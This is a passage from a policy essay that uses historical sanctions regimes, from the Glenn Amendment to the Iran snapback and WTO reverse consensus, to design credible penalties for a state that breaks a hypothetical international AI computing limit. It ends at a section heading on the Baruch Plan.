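| October 25, 1999 | Congress allows waivers of all the sanctions, with no time limit |
| September 22, 2001 | President Bush waives the remaining nuclear sanctions |

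The last step came eleven days after the September 11 attacks, although the Bush administration was already reviewing the sanctions in August. Neither country had given up its weapons. Congress did keep part of the threat, because under the 1999 law, now in the U.S. Code, a country's waivers lapse if it tests again.

Arland would lose 0.5 from eight months of closed markets, and it stays in the Accord only if it expects to lose more than 0.26 of that. Clinton waived most of the economic sanctions on India after 202 days. If markets stayed closed to Arland for that long, it would lose about 0.41, enough to keep it in the Accord. But the farm exemption came after only 62 days. If Dunmere and the others reopened their markets to Arland's AI services that quickly, Arland would lose about 0.13 and would defect.

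### What the sanctions cost

The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) used a trade model to estimate that the sanctions cost India $320 million, Pakistan $57 million and the United States $161 million. By that estimate, the United States lost about 43 cents for every dollar the two targets lost. India's government put its own cost at about $1.5 billion in 1998. American companies also told the commission that foreign customers had begun to see them as unreliable suppliers, a perception that could outlast the sanctions.

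Morrow and Carriere found a much larger effect on Pakistan, mainly because they counted other governments' actions. The United States had less than 18% of the votes at the IMF and the World Bank, but the other members of the G-8 group of large economies joined it in withholding loans. Pakistan was still waiting for $1.2 billion from an IMF credit. Its foreign currency reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November, and its government cut its growth forecast from 6% to 3.1%. Pakistan added to the damage by freezing all foreign currency accounts on the day of its first test, so the sanctions explain only part of it.

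India had large reserves and did not depend on the IMF. Cutting off new development loans also had little immediate effect, because the World Bank pays out a project loan over four to eight years. In the year to March 1999, aid payments to India fell by only 5%.

Investors watched closely for signs that the sanctions would end. On July 16, the day after the Senate approved Brownback's waiver, Indian shares rose 3.7% and Pakistani shares almost 7%, although the waiver was not yet law. Morrow and Carriere concluded that Congress should keep the sanctions automatic and allow waivers, if at all, only by a further act of Congress. Requiring an act of Congress would have been stricter than allowing a presidential waiver, but Congress took only two months to pass its first exemption.

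### The Pressler Amendment

Before 1998 the United States relied on a different kind of law for Pakistan, the Pressler Amendment of 1985. Pakistan could receive American aid and military equipment only if the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

This rule was strict on paper, because the penalty would take effect if the president did nothing, but presidents signed the certificate every year through October 1989. President George H. W. Bush declined to sign in October 1990, and no president certified Pakistan after that. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in early 1989, so the United States needed Pakistan much less by 1990. The timing suggests that the finding depended on how much the penalty would harm US interests as well as on the state of Pakistan's program.

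Presidents could do this because outsiders cannot easily see whether a country has a bomb. A nuclear test is much harder to deny. The Accord's members face a problem closer to Pressler's, since Arland's data center is secret until the inspectors find it. If Corvia's trade minister had to certify every month that Arland was complying, the minister could keep signing while the evidence built up. The inspectors' published report would be a better trigger for sanctions.

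The Pressler Amendment also led to a dispute over 28 F-16 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had bought and the United States could no longer deliver. In 1998, Clinton agreed to pay $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods as compensation.

### Whether such laws deter anyone

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons despite a law that made sanctions practically certain. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that these are the wrong cases for judging whether the threat of sanctions works.

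He argues that selection hides the successes of sanctions threats, because sanctions are imposed only on governments that the threat failed to deter. In a hypothetical case, ten governments want nuclear weapons. Eight depend heavily on the United States and would lose more from sanctions than they would gain from a bomb. The other two depend on it very little. If all ten believe the threat, the eight never start a program and the two go ahead. The United States imposes sanctions on those two, and neither gives in. A study of only the imposed sanctions would find no successes in two attempts, although the threat deterred eight of the ten governments.

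Miller analyzed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, including those that never started a nuclear weapons program, because a sample limited to countries with programs would leave out the ones that were deterred. He also used his own data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In his account, the threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law and the United States began to use them regularly. After that, he finds, sanctions deterred other countries from starting programs but failed to stop those already under way. South Korea and Taiwan were exceptions, holding back even though they had already begun. The countries that still pursued weapons were inward-looking and had little to lose. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of him, nearly a dozen countries began programs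 between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

Selection also affects research on other kinds of sanctions. In a study submitted for publication in 2001, Nooruddin estimated two equations together, one for whether a government imposes sanctions and one for whether they succeed. The unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to work. This result fits Miller's argument, but it does not show how many breaches the threat of sanctions prevented.

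Other factors may explain some of the decline. Countries that depend on the United States for their security often have its military protection as well, so they have less need for a bomb. Most countries also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and might have caused some of the decline anyway. Miller expects dependent countries to be more sensitive to norms that the United States promotes, and the effect of norms is hard to separate from fear of penalties. And if only a couple of programs have begun since 1980, one or two more would make the decline noticeably smaller.

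Reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject mostly accepted his evidence. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for reviews of security research, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions "convincing". Another contributor asked whether Congress could still sustain such a policy now that the parties are so divided, and pointed to President Trump's reversal of the nuclear deal with Iran.

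The threat of sanctions may have partly worked even on India. Morrow and Carriere cite a former Indian president, Ramaswamy Venkataraman, who said that India finished preparing for a test in 1983 but shelved it because of international pressure. He said the same thing happened in 1995. That pressure included more than the Glenn Amendment, but a threat that delays a breach by years is still useful. In the Accord, a delay would give the inspectors more time to find the data center.

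If Miller is right, the members most likely to defect from a coalition are those its sanctions hurt least. Penalties sized to deter the average member would then fail to deter the one most likely to break the rules. The Accord's members should make the penalties large enough to deter Arland, and check each year whether Arland has found other chip suppliers or other customers.

### Bills about an attack on Taiwan

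Members of Congress have recently proposed similar laws to deter China from attacking Taiwan. The most detailed is the *Sanctions Targeting Aggressors of Neighboring Democracies with Taiwan Act of 2026*, or STAND with Taiwan Act, which Senator Dan Sullivan and seven colleagues introduced in March. The bill states that China's leaders "must understand" that an invasion would have catastrophic economic consequences for their country.

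At least every 30 days, the president would have to determine whether China had carried out, or was about to carry out, any of the listed acts, such as a blockade, a missile attack or the seizure of an outlying island. If so, most of the sanctions would have to follow within three days, including a ban on American investment in Chinese AI and chip manufacturing, and penalties for financial messaging companies that keep serving sanctioned Chinese banks. Tariffs would follow within 15 days.

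The president would still have wide discretion. Some of the triggers are visible acts, but others, such as "planning to engage imminently" in an attack, require a judgment about intentions. The tariff can be "up to" 500%, with no minimum, so a very small increase might satisfy the law. The president could also waive sanctions for 90 days at a time, as often as he liked. He would have to determine that the waiver served national security and Taiwan's lasting security, and notify Congress, but Congress would not have to vote.

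Congress could make the finding itself, by passing a joint resolution under strict limits on debate. This would help if a president merely delayed. But a president who opposed the sanctions could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

| Law or bill | Who finds the breach | Duty to act | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn Amendment | The president, after a nuclear explosion | Immediate, with one short delay allowed | A new act of Congress |
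| Pressler Amendment | The president, who must certify each year that there is no bomb | Aid stops if there is no certificate | The president signs the certificate |
| STAND with Taiwan bill | The president every 30 days, or Congress by joint resolution | Within 3 days for most sanctions, 15 for tariffs | Renewable 90-day presidential waivers |

According to the Arms Control Association, one reason legislators like waivers is that they can appear tough by voting for sanctions while leaving the president responsible for imposing them and for any resulting harm.

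The STAND with Taiwan Act is still in the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *STAND with Taiwan Act of 2026* (2026). The House passed the PROTECT Taiwan Act in February 2026, but it has been in a Senate committee since then, according to The Lobby News' *PROTECT Taiwan Act*. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. The U.S. Senate's *Deter PRC Aggression Against Taiwan Act* (2025), which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved in October 2025, aims to develop economic tools before any attack, so that the United States can act immediately.

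### What the Accord's members could enact

Each member of the Tarn Accord could pass a law against any member that breaks the computing limit, before anyone knows who that will be. For a breach by Arland, the four laws might divide the work like this, in addition to closing all four markets to Arland's AI services:

| Member | Measure | Who would want exemptions | Who could waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
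| Corvia | Stop deliveries of chips and spare parts, including orders already paid for | Chipmakers | Parliament only |
| Belmark | Stop renting cloud computing to Arland's AI developers | Cloud companies | Parliament only |
| Dunmere | Stop payments to Arland's AI companies | Firms and hospitals that use their services | The health minister, once, for hospitals only |
| Estholm | Freeze Arland's government funds in Estholm's banks | Banks | A court, for humanitarian payments only |

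These measures would take effect quickly, which matters because the members have only eight months to respond. Penalties like the ban on new development loans to India would be of little use to them. The members also need to write the detailed rules before a breach. In 1998 the US Commerce Department did not publish its list of Indian and Pakistani organizations subject to special export controls until November 19, more than six months after India's tests. A similar delay would use up more than three-quarters of the Accord's eight months.

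If the members choose exemptions in advance, they could exempt almost half of the penalties by value and still deter Arland, provided Arland believed they would impose the rest. Dunmere could therefore let its hospitals keep using Arland's AI services temporarily. That would remove one of the strongest arguments for a general exemption, which might otherwise pass as easily as the one for wheat.

Waivers are more dangerous because they can suspend everything at once. Suppose the members copied the STAND bill and let their leaders suspend all the trade penalties for 90 days. After one waiver, about five months of penalties would remain, and Arland would lose roughly 0.31, which is still enough to deter it. If the leaders then renewed the waiver, only about two months would remain, and the loss would fall to 0.13, which is too little to deter it.

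The members could also compensate the companies and governments that bear the greatest costs. Corvia loses about 0.03 when it stops selling chips, while the other three loyal members together gain about 0.20 from the cutoff. If each of the three committed in its own law to pay Corvia a little over 0.01 for as long as the sales were stopped, Corvia would no longer lose by punishing Arland. Its chipmakers would also have less reason to lobby for an exemption.

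A later parliament could still repeal any of these laws, along with any clause meant to delay repeal, unless the country's constitution prevented it. Putting the sanctions in the treaty itself could make it harder for any one member to withdraw.

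## Treaty sanctions that take effect unless members stop them

Unlike a national law, a treaty can bind all the members, but it has to settle what happens when they disagree about a breach. Under most treaties, sanctions take effect only if enough members vote for them, whereas under a reversed default they take effect unless enough members vote to stop them.

### The League of Nations and Italy

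Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant (1919) required no vote to trigger sanctions. If a member went to war in breach of its promise to seek a peaceful settlement first, the other members had to treat this as "ipso facto" (by that very fact) an act of war against themselves. They promised to cut off all trade and financial dealings with the attacker "immediately".

The League's members soon weakened this promise. The United States had stayed out of the League, so American firms could take over any trade that members gave up, and small states did not want to blockade powerful neighbors. In October 1921 the League's Assembly adopted resolutions that let each member decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. The Council could give an opinion and recommend a starting date, and members could tighten the sanctions gradually. The Assembly meant the resolutions as guidance until its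 amendments to Article 16 took effect, but the amendments never did.

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member, on October 3, 1935. Within about a week some fifty governments agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant, but they did not cut off all trade. A committee drew up measures for each government to adopt: an arms embargo and bans on lending to Italy, importing its goods and selling it certain raw materials. These took effect on November 18, 46 days after the invasion. They did not cover coal, steel or oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

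The League's members discussed an oil embargo all winter but never imposed one. Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany and feared that an embargo would lead to war in the Mediterranean. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the members lifted the sanctions in July. Hitler's interpreter later recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. That may be an exaggeration, because American companies could have kept selling Italy oil.

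Under a rule like the one from 1921, Corvia's government would be just as free. It could question the inspectors' report, or accept it but stop selling something less valuable than chips.

### The same votes with a different default

Suppose the Accord's four other members vote on whether to punish Arland, and a motion needs three votes to pass. Belmark, Arland's closest rival, wants the sanctions. Corvia opposes them because of its chip sales. Dunmere and Estholm would like Arland punished but abstain because they fear it will retaliate against any government that votes for sanctions.

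If three members must approve the sanctions, only Belmark votes for them and they don't take effect. If three members must vote to stop the sanctions, only Corvia does, and they take effect even though none of the four governments' preferences have changed.

| For sanctions | Against | Abstaining | Result if three must approve | Result if three must block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Sanctions | Sanctions |
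| 2 | 2 | 0 | None | Sanctions |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | None | Sanctions |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | None | None |

The default affects the outcome only when neither side can get three votes. If three members want to spare Arland the sanction, they can do so under either rule.

Fear of revenge makes a deadlock likely, but under the reversed default a deadlock lets the sanctions begin, so Dunmere can allow them without ever voting for them. Arland would need three members to vote openly in its favor to stop the sanctions, whereas under the ordinary rule it only has to keep two members from voting yes, which it can do by frightening them.

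### How snapback works

The best-known example of sanctions that take effect unless members stop them concerns Iran. Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear program. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on the program in a deal with six powers and the European Union, and the Council agreed to lift the sanctions.

The Council has fifteen members. A resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could therefore have vetoed new sanctions. Resolution 2231 avoided this problem with the procedure known as snapback. The text, which appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out these steps:

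1. A state that belongs to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance". No court or inspector has to agree.
2. A 30-day clock starts. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote before the 30 days are over.
3. The resolution needs nine votes and no veto, like any other.
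4. If it fails, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The 30 days allow time for a settlement. If the complaining state tells the Council that the parties have resolved the issue, sanctions relief continues. The resolution also protects companies from punishment for business they did lawfully while the relief lasted, which gives them less reason to lobby against snapback.

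Because the Council voted on continuing the relief, a veto favored sanctions. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could bring the sanctions back even if the other fourteen members objected. Germany could start the process but had no veto. Snapback therefore moved the decision from the Council as a whole to a few governments, any of which could act alone or do nothing.

Governments disagreed over whether the United States could still use snapback to restore UN sanctions after it left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. It tried to do so in August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, and hardly any government treated the sanctions as restored.

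### Snapback in September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on August 28, 2025, 51 days before Resolution 2231 was due to expire, which would have ended their power to act. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, France's representative said that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019, six years earlier.

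Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) recounts that their letter cited more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. The three governments offered to postpone snapback if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On September 9, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, agreed in Cairo on how to restart inspections. The arrangement contained no deadlines, and the three governments did not think it was enough.

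South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, had proposed the required resolution to continue the relief. On September 19, four members voted for it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, and every member voted the same way. Both resolutions needed nine votes and got four, so they would have failed even without a veto.

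These votes follow the same pattern as the Accord example, but with real governments. If the nine governments that opposed the relief had instead proposed new sanctions, they would have had exactly the votes they needed, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal, so the ordinary rule would probably have produced no sanctions. Under the reversed default, the old sanctions returned on September 28 (the evening of September 27 in New York).

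Russia refused to accept this. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," its representative said after the second vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Russia and China argued that the Europeans had broken their own obligations by keeping sanctions on Iran, and had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification by a member of the deal.

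Iran's president said his country would stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Iran also said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The sanctions therefore put at risk the inspections the three governments had been trying to restore. Arland could likewise expel the Accord's inspectors from its registered data centers on the day the penalties began.

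It is hard to know whether the threat of snapback deterred Iran. As Davenport notes, Iran complied at first and resumed prohibited activities only after President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018. American sanctions had returned before Iran resumed those activities, so it was already suffering much of the punishment while it complied, and snapback could add less. Schelling's point that a threat often needs an accompanying promise seems to apply here.

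### Legal effect and material effect

A sanction has legal effect when governments have a duty to apply it, and material effect when the target loses money, goods or technology. Snapback took legal effect on schedule, at least in the view of the UN Secretariat and most of the Council. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the Secretariat restored the list of sanctioned people and companies, along with the website of the committee that oversees the sanctions. Russia and China maintain that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that its expiry took the issue off the Council's agenda.

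The two governments could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could obstruct their enforcement. In June 2026 Russia forced a vote on whether the Council could meet to discuss the committee's work. The Council voted eleven to two to hold the meeting, but the American representative said that obstruction was delaying the committee's regular report.

The Council also needed a panel of experts to investigate violations. Snapback restored the panel's mandate, but appointing its members required consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The UN Secretary-General proposed candidates, but the Council never approved them, so the panel had no members for a year. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the mandate, although eleven Council members voted for the extension.

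Resolution 2231 reversed the default for only one decision, whether the sanctions would return. Appointing the experts and renewing their mandate still required agreement, so a deadlock on either favored Iran.

France said it would study how to make sure that governments enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team that includes France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, like the one formed for North Korea after Russia ended UN monitoring there in 2024 (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). By October 1 the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). Britain's ambassador said that the sanctions remained in force and binding on every UN member (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*,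 2026). A monitoring team outside the UN could publish violations, but it could not make Russia or China act on them.

The restored UN measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, forbid arms deals and penalize missile development. Their material effect is difficult to measure because the United States already had severe sanctions of its own, the European Union brought back its own at the end of September 2025, and Iran was at war with Israel and the United States in 2026. But the UN measures have not brought Iran back into compliance. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council again, according to Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*.

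### Fines for budget deficits in the European Union

After its members failed to punish two of the largest among them by ordinary vote, the European Union adopted sanctions that take effect unless members stop them. EU rules limit a government's budget deficit to 3% of GDP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends action against governments that exceed the limit, and the member states' finance ministers decide whether to take it.

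In 2003 France and Germany were both over the EU's deficit limit, and the Commission recommended moving them a step closer to fines. On November 25 the recommendations failed to win a qualified majority, which is well over half of the ministers' weighted votes. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. The ministers then put both procedures on hold. The EU's highest court annulled that decision in 2004 but accepted that nobody could force the ministers to reach the required majority.

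In 2011, during the euro debt crisis, the EU introduced reverse qualified majority voting for fines on countries that use the euro. If the Commission recommends a fine, it takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. A few large countries can no longer protect each other from fines just by withholding their votes.

The rule faced a serious test in July 2016, when the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. Each country faced a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. But the Commission could recommend a smaller fine, or none, after considering a government's reasons. It recommended no fine for either country, and the ministers agreed in August.

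The reversed default worked as the rules required, but the Commission had recommended a fine of zero. The 2011 change had made it harder for ministers to reject the Commission's recommendation, which also made the Commission's judgment more important. Both governments had already imposed years of unpopular spending cuts, and Britain had just voted to leave the EU, so the commissioners probably saw little to gain from fining either government. This is a reason for the Accord to fix the size of the penalties in the treaty instead of letting somebody propose them after a breach.

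### Trade rulings that nobody can finish

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes penalties even harder to block. If a panel of experts rules that a government has broken trade rules, the ruling becomes binding unless all the members agree to reject it, a procedure called reverse consensus. Rejection is almost impossible because the government that won the case would have to agree to it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, for example with tariffs, and the members can refuse only by consensus. Under the trade system the WTO replaced in 1995, the losing government could block the ruling by itself.

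A government that loses before a WTO panel can still avoid a binding ruling indefinitely by appealing. The panel's ruling can't take effect until the appeal is over, and the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. It needs three, and governments appoint them by consensus, so the United States, which accused the body of exceeding its powers, was able to block new appointments. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore in a case brought by the EU.

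Some governments, including the EU and China, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them. As with the experts on Iran, the reversed default applied to the ruling but not to appointing the people needed to complete it.

Even a completed case only gives the winner permission to retaliate. A small country may decide that tariffs on a large trading partner would mostly hurt its own consumers, and not impose them. Corvia faces the same problem, and reverse consensus does not solve it.

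### A ladder of penalties for middle powers

Proposed AI treaties differ in how much discretion they give members after a breach. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), members "can employ" agreed enforcement mechanisms, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the draft recognizes a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. Members may act on these provisions, but each can also wait for the others to act.

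Eva Behrens and co-authors propose a more automatic arrangement for middle powers, which cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop one alone. The agreement would define red lines for AI research and attach countermeasures to each. As a state crossed more dangerous lines, the members would jointly impose stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of both world economic output and world population.

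When members act together, a target that wants to retaliate has to spread its retaliation over many countries, and no member has to risk going first. The 20% thresholds also protect early members, because a government can sign without confronting a superpower until the coalition is large enough to matter. The gradual steps follow Schelling's advice to divide a large threat into smaller ones.

Unlike the Accord's sanctions, this ladder also applies to states outside the agreement, including the United States and China. A superpower could offer each member in turn better trade terms for leaving. Heavy penalties for leaving might prevent this, but the remaining members would have to be willing to impose those too.

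According to the proposal itself, economic isolation may not be enough once a superpower believes it is close to superintelligence. Under the inequality used for Arland, defection is worth 4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 3.24 to a superpower with V = 4, d = 0.1 and w = 0.9. Even if sanctions were certain, the loss from them would have to exceed 2.24, over twice the value of continued cooperation. The ladder therefore has the best chance of working early, while w is still low.

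### Which states may lawfully punish

A reversed default can oblige members to punish, but international law limits what they may do. If Corvia has no treaty duty to sell chips to Arland, it can stop at any time. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. But if Corvia has promised to sell them, for example in a trade agreement, stopping is a breach unless the law excuses it.

States usually excuse the act as a countermeasure, a response to the other state's own breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply and be proportionate to the injury. The state taking it should normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it may take urgent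 steps to protect its rights.

The articles clearly allow an injured state to take countermeasures. They leave open whether other states may do so to defend a shared rule, because the Commission found too little settled practice in 2001. Governments have since done this more often. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many governments that it had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves, but lawyers still disagree about the legal basis.

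Estholm could probably claim a right to act against Arland, even though Arland's secret data center does Estholm no direct harm. The articles also treat a state as injured if a breach radically changes the position of every other party to the agreement. The standard example is a disarmament treaty, in which each state gives up weapons only because the others do. A shared limit on AI training looks very similar, so all four members could probably claim to be injured.

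This argument would not help a coalition of middle powers against a superpower that never accepted the limit, because the superpower would have broken no promise to them. The coalition could still refuse to sell it anything they had no duty to sell. Breaking existing trade agreements would need another justification, such as their national security exceptions. Treating AI research as an armed attack would be much more controversial.

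The Accord's members can avoid most of these questions by writing the exact penalties into the treaty. Arland would then have consented in advance to the closing of its markets, and no member would need to prove it was injured.

### A snapback clause for the Tarn Accord

The inspectors could trigger the clause by reporting that a member is operating an unregistered data center above a stated size. Seven days later, the penalties would take effect unless three of the other four members voted to stop them. The treaty would list the penalties in full, and the national laws described earlier would require each government to apply them.

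The clock should run for seven days rather than Iran's 30, because a 30-day clock would use up one of the eight months that the members have to respond. With the longer clock, Arland would avoid about 0.06 of its 0.5 loss from closed markets and could spend the month buying chips. The clause should also have no expiry date, so that the members never have to choose between using it and letting it lapse.

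Reluctant members would still have ways to avoid punishing Arland:

| Stage | Rule in the clause | Where discretion returns |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The inspectors' report starts the clock | Governments press the inspectors to delay the report or soften it |
| Vote | Penalties start unless three members stop them | Arland pays members to vote its way |
| Penalties | The treaty fixes the full list | Officials read the list narrowly, as the US Treasury did with bank loans in 1998 |
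| Monitoring | The monitors stay until three members vote to remove them | Governments withhold money, visas or customs data |
| Compliance | National laws require each member to act | A government disputes the report or does not enforce its law |

If a monitor's term ends and the members cannot agree on a successor, the old monitor should stay in office. This rule is a response to what happened with Iran. An appeal should not suspend the penalties, or Arland could appeal and wait, as Indonesia did.

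Arland might be able to buy the votes it needs cheaply. Suppose each loyal member gains at most 0.07 from the chip cutoff, and Corvia, which loses from it overall, will side with Arland without payment. Under the ordinary rule, Arland needs only one more member to withhold its vote, which would cost up to 0.07. The clause requires three votes to stop the penalties, so Arland would have to pay two members, or about 0.14. Even if stopping the penalties required all four votes, paying three members would cost about 0.20, which is less than the 0.26 Arland can spend before defection stops being worthwhile.

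A higher threshold would raise the price of buying enough votes to stop the penalties, but it would also let a single member, such as Arland's rival Belmark, keep them in place. The members are also protected because Arland cannot easily buy votes on credit. If it gains a decisive advantage, nobody can make it pay, so a sensible government would demand the money first. Large payments in the seven days before a vote would be harder to hide.

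After the vote, the result depends on which governments act. Suppose Arland would lose 0.25 if Dunmere closed its market, 0.15 if Belmark did, and 0.05 each if Corvia and Estholm did. If Dunmere alone refuses to recognize the sanctions, Corvia's chip cutoff still lowers the value of defection to 0.99, and losing the other three markets lowers it to 0.74. If Corvia alone refuses, Arland still gets chips but loses 0.45 in trade, so defection is worth 0.81. Arland stays in the Accord in both cases. If Corvia and Dunmere both refuse, Arland loses only 0.20 and defection is worth 1.06, so Arland would defect even though the sanctions were legally in force.

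## Handing the decision to an international body

Under the snapback clause, Arland would still defect if both Corvia and Dunmere refused to recognize the penalties. The members could instead delegate the decision to a body that none of them fully controls, such as an enforcement board in Estholm. *Agents or Trustees?* (Alter 2008), a study of international courts, quotes a standard definition of delegation, in which a principal (here, the member governments) grants an agent (the board) limited authority to act on its behalf and can take that authority back.

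Unlike an automatic rule, a board still has to decide whether to punish. An automatic rule closes Arland's markets whenever the inspectors report an unregistered data center above the limit, while a board could first find out whether somebody had forgotten to register it. But a board can also decide to overlook a real breach. Delegation therefore makes the threat more credible only if the board has stronger reasons to punish than the governments do.

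### An enforcer stricter than the members

Central banks face a version of the flood plain problem. Once workers have signed wage contracts expecting low inflation, a government can temporarily raise employment by letting prices rise faster than the workers expected. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets more inflation and no extra jobs. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does.

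In a common simplified version of the model, the government wants employment k points above its normal level and puts weight a on inflation relative to employment. Average inflation is then k/a. If k = 2 and a = 1, inflation averages 2%. A banker with a = 4 lowers it to 0.5% without changing average employment.

The strict banker does worse when a shock hits the economy. Suppose the shock would lower employment by one point if the bank did nothing. The bank lets inflation rise to reduce the loss, and employment falls by a/(1 + a) points, which is 0.5 with the government's weight on inflation and 0.8 with the strict banker's. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

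The Accord's members have a similar choice. A board that only added up the interests of the four loyal members would stop the chip sales, because their joint gain of 0.27 exceeds Corvia's loss of 0.10. It would not close the markets, because doing so after the breach would bring the four nothing, even though Arland would lose 0.5. If closing the markets also left the four worse off by a combined 0.12, they would need a board that valued punishing a breach for its own sake at more than 0.12.

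A board that valued it at 0.15 would close the markets once it was 80% sure of a breach (0.12 / 0.15 = 0.8). A board that valued it at 1 would act when it was only 12% sure, and might punish members because of a rumor. The members should therefore choose people somewhat stricter than themselves, but not much stricter.

### Agents and trustees

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone, whose argument Alter builds on, holds that governments delegate either to save time and effort or to make a promise believable. In the first case, they pick someone loyal and keep control. If they want to be believed, they do better to pick someone whose values visibly differ from their own and then leave that person alone, because an agent who had to follow a politician's directions, Majone wrote, "could not possibly enhance the commitment".

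Alter uses "trustee" only for a delegate whom governments choose to gain credibility. A trustee has a professional reputation, decides by its own judgment, and acts for a beneficiary such as the public. Governments can control an ordinary agent by threatening to fire it, refuse to reappoint it, cut its budget or rewrite its mandate. These threats work less well on a trustee, who may prefer punishment to losing a reputation for independence. Governments are more likely to keep cases away from a trustee or argue publicly that it is wrong.

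Alter quotes the legal scholar Paul Stephan, who doubts that trustees are so independent because international judges have good reason not to upset the countries that can replace them. She objects that such theories can explain almost any ruling, which makes them hard to refute with evidence. But governments do try to influence judges through appointments. In *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, Elsig and Pollack (2012) found that appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body were highly political, and that governments increasingly backed candidates who shared their views.

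Governments also find it hard to let a delegate act independently. Franchino (2002) tested Majone's argument on 601 provisions of European Union legislation. Provisions that delegated power for credibility generally came with more legal constraints than those that delegated it for efficiency, the opposite of what the argument would suggest.

If each member of the Accord's board served a single eight-year term, no government could use reappointment to reward or punish them. But voters could not remove the board either. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, attributes the EU's nonpolitical style of policymaking to voters who want economic integration but not political union. Voters might more readily accept a board that only enforced a computing limit than one with a broad mandate over AI.

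### What the board needs

Delegation adds credibility under four conditions:

1. The body wants to punish a breach.
2. It controls something the target needs.
3. Governments cannot quickly overrule it.
4. It does not depend on the target for money or votes.

Many international bodies control nothing the target needs. If the Accord's board could only ask Corvia to stop its chip sales, Corvia would still refuse.

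The board would have more power if every member paid it a deposit on joining. Suppose Arland's deposit was worth 0.30 and the board kept it after a breach. Defection would then be worth 1.26 − 0.30 = 0.96, and Arland would comply even if no government did anything. The forfeited money should not go to the other members, because they would then profit from a false accusation. The main difficulty is that the deposit is large, almost a third of what the Accord is worth to Arland.

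The target can also cripple a board that depends on it for money. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States stopped paying its dues, as American laws from the 1990s required. Those dues made up 22% of the agency's budget. Arland would probably pay much of the board's costs because of its large AI industry, so the board should collect at least two years' budget in advance.

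### The Baruch Plan

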